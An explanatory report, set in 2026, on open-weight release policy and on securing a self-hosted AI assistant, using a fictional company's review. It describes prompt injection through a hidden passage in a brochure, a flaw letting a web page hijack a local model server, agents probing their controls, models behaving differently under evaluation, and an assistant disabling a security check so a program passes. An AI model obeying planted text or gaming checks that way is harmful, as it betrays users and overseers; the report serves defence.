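The two sides disagree partly because they have different people in mind. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses a welfare model to compare the benefits and harms of different release policies mathematically. The model treats three groups separately: sophisticated attackers, who have the money or skill to find another AI model; opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is easy to get; and defenders, many of them small organisations.

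If a developer withholds its model, each group *i* finds an adequate substitute at a rate λᵢ per year. The chance that a member of the group has one after *t* years is

1 − e^(−λᵢt)

A public release gives everyone access at once, so it adds only the remaining e^(−λᵢt). In the paper's example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who need about 13 months on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who need about 17. Opportunistic attackers have a rate close to zero. The formula then gives these results after one year:

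| Group | Has a substitute anyway | Has access only because of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Almost none | Almost all |

With these numbers, withholding the model delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers, as supporters of open weights argue, but it delays opportunistic attackers the most. The better policy depends on how much damage opportunistic attackers would do, how much protection defenders would build with the model, and how much weight one gives to a release being permanent.

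The paper compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with default safeguards was best in 43.6% of them. Giving selected defenders a head start before a public release was best in 31.3%, hosted or otherwise controlled access in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Default safeguards do well even though skilled attackers can remove them, because they still discourage some casual misuse.

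These percentages depend on the range of assumptions, which the author chose for illustration, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. With wider ranges, controlled access won 32.3% of the time, almost as often as release with safeguards (33.4%).

Hugging Face's experience is an example of the delay that the paper describes. The company found a substitute during the investigation because Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 a month earlier. Nobody knows how long a typical defender would take to find one, how often providers block legitimate investigations, or how quickly they grant exceptions, and one company's experience isn't enough to estimate any of these.

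### Vetted access for defenders

Providers argue that they can help defenders without releasing their models' weights or lowering guardrails for everyone. They check who a customer is and then relax some safeguards for that customer. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should grow with trust and safeguards.

OpenAI had such a programme before the breach. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published in May, lists malware analysis among the tasks for which approved defenders meet fewer refusals. They still may not use the models to steal login details or attack other people's systems. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the programme only after the July attack. Earlier approval might have let Hugging Face's team analyse its evidence with an OpenAI model, so the refusals are a stronger argument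 for arranging access before an emergency than for avoiding hosted models.

Anthropic had a similar programme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, and expanded it in October. It now has three levels of access, and the lowest covers incident response and malware analysis. Individuals as well as organisations can apply for that level. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which is slow during a break-in, given that the agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days. Approved users may still get refusals, because the classifiers continue to make mistakes.

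Vetting does less to keep evidence private. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Some organisations are exempt, and others will eventually be able to store the data in their own cloud systems. For a company that must not share its evidence, a self-hosted model may still be the only suitable choice.

Lee thinks defenders should not depend on a provider's approval. "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is," he writes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* allows for both a tested model and an exception process, and suggests that providers could offer an emergency mode for identified responders, limited to one case, with an isolated workspace, secure logs and a review afterwards. Such a mode would need strong protection against account theft, since a criminal who hijacked a responder's account would get a capable model with fewer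 refusals.

Google started its own programme in September. According to Radware, participating organisations must limit access to their internal security, incident response or testing teams.

Anthropic has also tried giving defenders a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of weaknesses with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask the model to write an attack. This arrangement suits repetitive tasks such as checking code, but is harder to apply to an investigation, in which analysts bring unfamiliar evidence and each answer leads to a new question.

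Restricted access is also meant to give defenders a head start. In June, according to IDM, Anthropic warned that other developers would probably release models with comparable cyber abilities within six to 12 months, possibly without adequate safeguards. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were public by November, five months after Mythos 5 came out.

Whether a head start of that length helps depends on how fast defenders use it. In the welfare model, a head start succeeds if a selected defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need about five months on average and attackers about 13, a one-year head start succeeds roughly 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, it succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely improve the odds.

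## Security review of a model deployed inside an organisation

An organisation that hosts its own model, as Hugging Face did during its investigation, takes over the protective work that a provider would otherwise do. Larkfield Pumps, a fictional company, is an example of what that involves.

Larkfield has 300 employees and runs an open-weight model on a server in its own building. Staff will use the model through an assistant that searches shared documents, reads the source code of the company's pump controllers and suggests changes to that code. The assistant also has three internal tools for looking up customer orders, opening IT requests and sending email. Before staff start using it, the company reviews its security with three threats in mind.

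An outsider may reach the model server over the internet or through another machine in the building. Access to the server alone gives the outsider free use of the model. Access to the assistant, perhaps with a stolen login, also gives them whatever its tools can reach.

An employee may misuse the assistant. For example, a sales manager about to join a competitor could ask it for every customer's contact details, order history and discounts. Sales managers have ordinary reasons to ask for all of these, so the model has no reason to refuse.

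Hostile text may redirect the agent while an honest employee is using it. For example, a supplier's brochure could contain a hidden passage telling any AI that reads it to email order data to an outside address. The model receives both the brochure and the employee's request as text, and it may follow either. This kind of hijacking, known as prompt injection, is first on the 2026 list of risks from OWASP, an open community for software security, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. An earlier list, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), cites cases in which hidden instructions made AI assistants leak data without anyone noticing.

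### Which guidance is binding

None of the main government guidance on AI agents binds a private company like Larkfield. The most detailed guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote together in May. The six include CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

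The NCSC published further advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models had done things nobody had approved. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies note that it may also apply to those that deploy them. The title uses the term "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order directed US agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence".

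NIST has not finished the document that would suit Larkfield best, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which will adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for assistants and agents. So far it has published only a concept paper and an outline of the version for predictive AI. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) came out as a preliminary draft, and NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December on a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to limit them.

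General law still applies to the company. Data protection law in the UK and EU requires it to secure personal data appropriately and to report within 72 hours any breach that puts people at risk, whether or not AI was involved. A customer's contract or an insurance policy can also make advice binding. US federal agencies must apply NIST's general catalogue to their own systems, but most private firms need not. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before Parliament in May 2026, when Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reported that the bill would carry over to the next session.

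There is little evidence of how well the recommended controls work on agents. The May guidance does not measure how much any control reduces harm. The six agencies that wrote it also warn that existing tests only partly capture real conditions, which can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. The NCSC expects effective practices to change as the evidence develops, according to DIGIT.

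The best evidence concerns the risks. For its 2026 list, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) compared its experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents. This comparison helps a company decide which risks to worry about, but it doesn't show which controls would have prevented the incidents. Most of the advice is long-standing security practice, supported largely by experience with ordinary software.

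### Purpose, owner and unofficial models

Larkfield first writes down what the assistant is for: finding technical documents, answering questions about orders and helping programmers. Payroll, personnel files and contracts under negotiation are outside its scope. The company makes the head of engineering the assistant's owner, with the authority to switch it off without asking anyone. DIGIT reports that the NCSC wants a person to be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it gets.

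The company also has to ask whether it needs an agent at all. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out much of what Larkfield wants, because a competitor or saboteur could do real damage with the source code of its pump controllers. Ordinary search software could find the documents, and programmers could paste short pieces of code into a model that has no tools. If Larkfield still wants the full assistant, the owner should record why it is departing from the advice and which controls are supposed to make the risk acceptable.

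Next, the IT department looks for models that staff already run without approval. It asks people about them and promises not to punish anyone. It also scans the company's network, reads its cloud bills and checks purchase records for powerful graphics cards. It finds a model on a programmer's workstation and a trial cloud server that the team had forgotten about since spring. Forgotten servers like this may be among the thousands that internet surveys find open to strangers.

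Larkfield shuts down the trial server and brings the workstation into the review, because the programmer has a good use for it. From then on, the company keeps a register of approved agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing such a register with the agents that are running and denying access to any not listed. The register won't include models that nobody has connected to company systems, so the IT department repeats the search every few months.

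### Where the weights came from

Anyone can publish an altered copy of an open-weight model under a similar name, so Larkfield downloads the weights from the developer's official page. It then calculates their fingerprint, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing even one number in the file would almost certainly change the fingerprint. Larkfield compares its result with the fingerprint the developer published and keeps a record of both.

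This check is less useful for the compressed versions, often made by volunteers, that many people run on ordinary hardware. Compression changes the weights, so a compressed version's fingerprint cannot match the original's. Larkfield can compress the official weights itself, or treat someone else's version as a different model and test it separately. It should also choose a file format that holds only data, since some older formats can run code when loaded.

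A matching fingerprint proves that the company has the developer's file, but the file may still be unsafe because the developer trained the model on poisoned data or made a mistake. Larkfield therefore has someone follow security notices about its model and the software that runs it. The six agencies recommend similar checks on every outside component, including tools, and also recommend keeping a list of approved versions.

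### Network access and the NemoClaw flaw

An attacker may be able to reach even a model server meant only for local use. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes. Oasis Security, which disclosed the flaw in August 2026, found that an attacker's web page could take control of the local model server behind an agent without logging in. The attacker could then plant hidden instructions that would affect every later conversation.

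A sandbox around the agent does not solve this problem because, in the company's words, "taking over the agent takes over its access and tools". If an attacker took over Larkfield's assistant, staff would keep using it as before while it followed the attacker's instructions.

NVIDIA fixed the flaw on macOS and Linux. The Windows installation only carried a warning, according to Elad Luz, head of research at Oasis Security. Nobody had reported an attack using the flaw by 25 August, so the case shows what was possible but is not evidence that users were harmed.

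Larkfield requires authentication for every connection to its model server, even though only people in the building are supposed to reach it. The NemoClaw flaw is a good reason for this precaution. The server accepts requests only from the machine that runs the assistant. The company also blocks the server from opening connections to the internet, which the server does not need for ordinary work.

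The NCSC's August advice supports this arrangement. It recommends denying network connections by default where possible, allowing only those that are necessary, and separating the model from the agent and its supporting systems. Separation limits the damage if someone breaks into one part. The NCSC also warns that an agent may find weaknesses in the controls around it, so the network's security should not depend on the agent behaving well.

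To test the access controls, the IT department tries to reach the server from outside the company, from the guest wireless network and from an ordinary employee's laptop. It tries both without a login and with the account of someone who has left the company. Every attempt should fail. The department repeats the tests after each software update, because an update can change the server's settings. It also compares the server's configuration with an approved copy, since checking only a fingerprint of the model's weights may not reveal instructions planted in the configuration.

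### What the assistant's tools may do

OWASP's 2026 list ranks "excessive agency" third, a term for agents that have more tools, permissions or independence than their work requires. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for agents, says in the project's announcement that expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. He advises companies to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". Companies can follow this advice without buying Zenity's products.

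Each tool in Larkfield's assistant uses the permissions of the employee who is asking, so an apprentice can use it to open only the documents that the apprentice is allowed to open. It would be simplest to give the assistant one account that can open every document, but an apprentice could then use it to get files that are off limits to them. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them.

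The tools check those permissions at every request, not just when the assistant starts. Otherwise an employee who changes jobs in the morning could still use their old permissions in the afternoon. The NCSC also recommends giving each agent a distinct identity and login details that expire quickly. NIST is still developing its work on this. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a series on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act.

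Permissions alone will not stop the brochure attack, since the employee reading the brochure may be allowed to see the orders and send email. The attack depends on the assistant being able to read text from strangers, access private data and send information out of the company, so removing any one of these abilities stops this attack. Larkfield decides that once the assistant has read an outside document, it cannot send external email in the same session without a person's approval.

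The six agencies recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They stress that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Larkfield's staff make about 3,000 requests a day. If one in 50 required approval, somebody would have to make 60 decisions a day, too many to consider carefully. The company requires approval only for external emails containing company data, changes to the controller code and bulk exports of customer records, which together come to about ten a day. The approval screen shows the actual recipient and attachments rather than relying on the assistant's summary, because an assistant that has followed hostile instructions may describe the email wrongly.

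Who approves an action also matters. An honest employee who sees an unfamiliar address on the screen can stop the brochure attack, but the departing sales manager would approve a customer export they had requested themselves. So Larkfield requires a second person to approve exports and code changes, and that person has to know enough about the work to recognise an odd request.

### Filters on requests, documents and answers

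Larkfield also has to replace the filters that a provider would run. Its filters check the documents and tool results that the assistant reads as well as the employee's messages, because a filter on messages alone would miss the passage in the brochure. They also check the model's answers and tool requests for passwords, large sets of customer records and unfamiliar destinations. The filters run between the assistant and the model, on a machine that ordinary users cannot reconfigure.

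The six agencies say that strong controls on inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks. A company shouldn't expect more, because when misuse is rare, even a good filter can flag more harmless requests than real cases. Suppose three of the 3,000 daily requests are misuse, and a filter catches 90% of misuse while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless requests. It would flag about three real cases and 30 harmless ones each day. If the company blocked them all, about 30 harmless requests would fail every day, and staff might go back to unofficial models. If it sent every flagged request to a reviewer, more than nine out of ten alerts would be false.

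Larkfield automatically blocks a request only when the filter raises a warning and the request involves a risky action, such as sending an external email. It records the other warnings and looks for repeated ones from the same account. This lets some bad requests through, which is acceptable only because the permissions limit what those requests can do.

### Why a refusal test is not enough

Larkfield's testers send the model 60 openly harmful requests, and it refuses them all. If the attempts are independent, the true rate at which it answers such requests could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who tried 20 similar requests would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

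More importantly, the test measures only one kind of behaviour. None of the three threats requires a request that sounds harmful:

- The sales manager asks for customer records in the same words as an honest colleague.
- The person who opens the brochure asks for a summary, and the harmful instruction comes from the document.
- An outsider on the server may want free computing for tasks that the model has no reason to refuse.

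GLM-5.2 showed a similar difference in the government tests, refusing most openly malicious requests but none of the exploit-development tasks. Someone who controls the server can also replace the model with a copy that never refuses. The NCSC therefore advises organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and setting enforceable limits on what it can do.

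Larkfield needs tests that resemble the threats it faces. A volunteer from the sales department tries to collect as many customer records as possible without triggering an alert, while a manager who knows about the exercise makes sure that no real data leave the company. Testers also plant harmless instructions in sample documents and check whether the assistant follows them by trying to send a message to an internal test mailbox. They judge the result by what the tools did, because the assistant may send the message and then refuse in its answer.

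They run each test many times because agents can react differently to the same request. An attack that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of going unnoticed in five runs, but only about a 4% chance in 30. However many runs they do, testers can only try attacks they have thought of, and the six agencies warn that models may behave differently under evaluation. The company therefore starts with 20 users and read-only tools, and adds people and permissions as it gains experience.

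### Logs, alerts and insider misuse

Insiders are the hardest of the three threats to detect because they have valid logins and plausible reasons for most requests. The six agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and, in the same message, to clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, even though the employee is not in the privileged IT group.

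The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and running agents where they cannot alter the logs. Larkfield goes a little further by sending a copy of its logs to a system that the assistant's administrators do not control. Administrators are potentially the most dangerous insiders because they can switch off a filter or load a different model, so changes of that kind require two people.

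Each log entry records the employee, the agent, the text the model received, the tools it requested, the result and any approval. The employee's name is necessary because, if entries listed only the agent, investigators could see that someone had exported 4,000 customer records but not who had asked for them. The six agencies describe a related problem, in which detection is delayed because actions taken under a trusted agent's identity look legitimate in the logs.

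The sales manager's requests would be hard to distinguish from normal work with a fixed rule. Alerts can instead be based on changes from a person's own past behaviour. If the manager usually opens 30 customer records a day and suddenly opens 900, someone outside the sales department gets an alert. The manager could avoid the alert by opening 40 a day for a month, so Larkfield also sets a monthly limit and reviews the recent activity of people who resign.

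The manager could have copied many of these records by hand, but the assistant can find and organise in minutes what would otherwise take days of searching. A limit on bulk access removes much of that advantage and hardly affects someone who needs a few records at a time.

Logging also has drawbacks. Long sessions produce huge, repetitive logs, and the agencies say it is hard to find anything meaningful in them. The logs also contain confidential documents and whatever employees have typed, which may include health problems or complaints about a manager. If everyone in IT could read them, they would be an easy target for the insiders that logging is meant to detect. Larkfield tells staff what it records, limits who can read the logs and deletes them after a set time.

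### Spending limits

OWASP's 2026 list includes "unbounded consumption", where a user or an attacker can use a model without effective limits. Because Larkfield owns its server, nobody can run up the large bills that follow when cloud accounts are stolen, but someone could still occupy the server for days. The company limits each account to one million tokens a day, several times what its heaviest users need. In the government tests, a single attempt at a simulated network attack could use up to 100 million tokens, which would take one Larkfield account 100 days.

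An intruder could combine several accounts, so the whole server also has a limit, with an alert when usage reaches half of it. The six agencies recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks, which would also stop an agent stuck in a loop, even if no attacker is involved.

The company also has a cloud account, as the forgotten trial server shows. Larkfield sets a spending cap on the account if the cloud provider offers one, and otherwise sets up immediate spending alerts. It also disables the AI services it doesn't use, because thieves have used stolen keys to turn such services on.

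### Shutdown and incident plan

The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. After someone closes the assistant's window, a scheduled task may keep running and a stolen access key will still work, so Larkfield's procedure cancels the assistant's login details, blocks its tools and then stops the model. The person on duty can do this without a manager's permission. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs before the Hugging Face breach but let testing continue, so Larkfield decides in advance which alerts require a shutdown.

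A shutdown is easier to order if people can work without the assistant. Each department therefore keeps a way to look up orders and documents by hand. Twice a year the company stops the assistant without warning, measures how long the shutdown takes and checks whether any part of it is still running.

The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA divide incident management into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They include collecting evidence, verifying containment before an agent resumes work and coordinating with affected parties. For Larkfield, this means copying the logs and the server's contents before reinstalling the server, and keeping the assistant off until containment is verified, even if the suspicious activity has stopped. The reporting stage also covers notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The practices make both steps voluntary,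 but data protection law may require some notifications.

The three agencies wrote the practices for what they call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. None of Larkfield's three threats fits that definition, because in each case the assistant receives instructions from someone, whether the sales manager, an attacker through the brochure, or an outsider on the server. The practices are still useful for all three. The definition also covers a danger missing from the company's list, an assistant that causes harm while trying to complete an innocent task. If an employee asks it to fix a failing program, it might disable the security check that makes the program fail. Narrow permissions and approval for code changes help in that case too.

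### Changes that require a new review

A review applies to one combination of model, tools, data and settings, so Larkfield repeats the relevant parts when any of these change. New weights need a new fingerprint check and a full set of misuse tests. Further training requires the same tests because it can weaken the model's refusals. After an update to the server software, Larkfield tests the network controls again.

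New tools deserve particular care because they can make existing tools more dangerous. Suppose Larkfield lets the assistant read employees' calendars so that it can arrange meetings. Anyone outside the company can send an invitation, and the assistant will read its description, so strangers gain another way to send it hostile instructions. A review of the calendar tool alone could easily miss this risk, because the damage would come through the order lookup and the email tool.

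The company keeps the last approved version of the model and its settings so that it can restore them if something goes wrong. It also repeats the whole review every year, even if the deployment hasn't changed, because attackers' methods will have changed.

### Replacements for the provider's safeguards

A company that switches from a hosted model to its own can compare its preparations with the safeguards it gave up, as the table does for Larkfield. Some providers offer more than others, so the first column describes what a well-guarded service would do.

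| Safeguard lost through self-hosting | Larkfield's replacement | Test | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | A login for every connection, tied to staff records | Try to connect from outside, from the guest network and with a former employee's account | Dated results and the current list of accounts |
| Control over which model version runs | Official weights, fingerprint checks and an approved configuration | Compare the running copy with the approved one | Both fingerprints, the download source and the approval |
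| Filters on requests and answers | The company's own filters, which also cover documents and tool requests | Send a fixed mixture of harmful and harmless examples | Missed cases and false alarms for each version |
| Safety testing before each new release | Misuse tests based on the company's own threats | Run the insider and planted-text exercises many times | The test cases, the number of runs and what the tools did |
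| Monitoring for suspicious patterns | Central logs, alerts and a person who responds to them | Imitate a bulk export without warning the person on duty | The alert and the time until someone acted |
| Staff who investigate abuse | A named investigator and logs that the assistant cannot change | Reconstruct an old session from the logs alone | The reconstruction and a list of gaps |
| Limits on use | Daily limits for each account and for the server | Exceed the limit with a test account | The time of the cut-off and the alert |
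| Repairs from the provider | A person who follows security notices and installs updates | Install an update on a separate copy and repeat the tests | The notice, the installation date and the test results |
| The power to withdraw the model | A shutdown procedure for the model, its tools and its login details | Stop everything without warning | The time taken and anything that kept running |

The table leaves out permissions and human approval because self-hosting does not remove them. A company has to set them with a hosted model too, but they matter more when it runs the model itself, because there may be nobody else to notice a mistake.

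The evidence column gives the owner more than the IT department's word that the controls work. It would also help if a regulator, insurer or customer asked what the company had done. Unlike a policy document, which shows only what the company intended, a dated test shows whether the control worked on that day.

### A separate model for the security team

The filters that protect Larkfield's assistant may block attack code that its security team needs to read during an investigation. Providers' safeguards stopped Hugging Face's investigators in the same way. Loosening the assistant's filters for everyone would be a poor solution, so the team gets its own model.

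The model runs on a separate machine with no connection to the assistant, the company's documents or the internet. Three named people can use it. They bring in only copies of evidence, and a person checks anything that leaves the machine. The team tests the model on old incidents before it is needed, to avoid finding out during an emergency that it is too slow or too large for the hardware.

A less restricted model can be an ordinary open-weight model run without the company's extra filters. Larkfield tries this first, and it is often all that an investigation requires. GLM-5.2, for example, analysed the Hugging Face evidence without refusing. A copy modified to remove the model's refusals may be less reliable.

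The isolation matters because a log from an attack, like the brochure, can contain text written to redirect the model. The investigator may also have recovered stolen passwords, which an agent with network access could use. If the model can only read files and write notes, a successful redirection can spoil the analysis but cannot start a new attack.

In its July advice for organisations considering agents, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends minimum permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, full logging and regular tests by people who try to break the system. The October practices are intended especially for organisations working with unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, according to gHale (2026) in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*. The review therefore applies to a security team too. The team needs different filters, but its network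 and access controls should be stricter than the assistant's.

### What a small organisation can afford

Larkfield can divide this work among an IT department, a security team and the assistant's owner, but a firm with 15 employees may have only one person who looks after its computers part-time. The official guidance does not say how much the controls cost, so a small firm has to make its own estimate.

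Suppose the first review takes that person 15 working days and the upkeep takes one day every two weeks. That comes to 41 days in the first year, or £16,400 at £400 a day, not counting hardware. A hosted assistant at £25 per person per month would cost £4,500 for the year. These prices are invented, but they illustrate how self-hosting can cost a small organisation more than a hosted service even though the weights are free. A hosted provider can charge less because it spreads the cost of its filters and investigators over many customers.

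A firm that uses a hosted service still has to manage its own logins, tool permissions and approvals. If it has to keep its data on the premises, it can reduce the security work by limiting what the model does. A model with no tools or memory, used only to summarise documents an employee gives it, cannot send an email or search the firm's files by itself. Hostile text in a document can still produce a misleading summary, but the employee can check it against the original. With this setup, the firm would need a login, a closed network, updates, a usable log and someone who can switch the server off.

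It would be a mistake to save money by keeping the tools and dropping the logs or approvals. The NCSC advises organisations to consider whether a lower-risk solution would do, and says that if they cannot understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions, "it is not ready for deployment". For the 15-person firm, that may mean using ordinary search software or waiting until a supplier it trusts can run the assistant.
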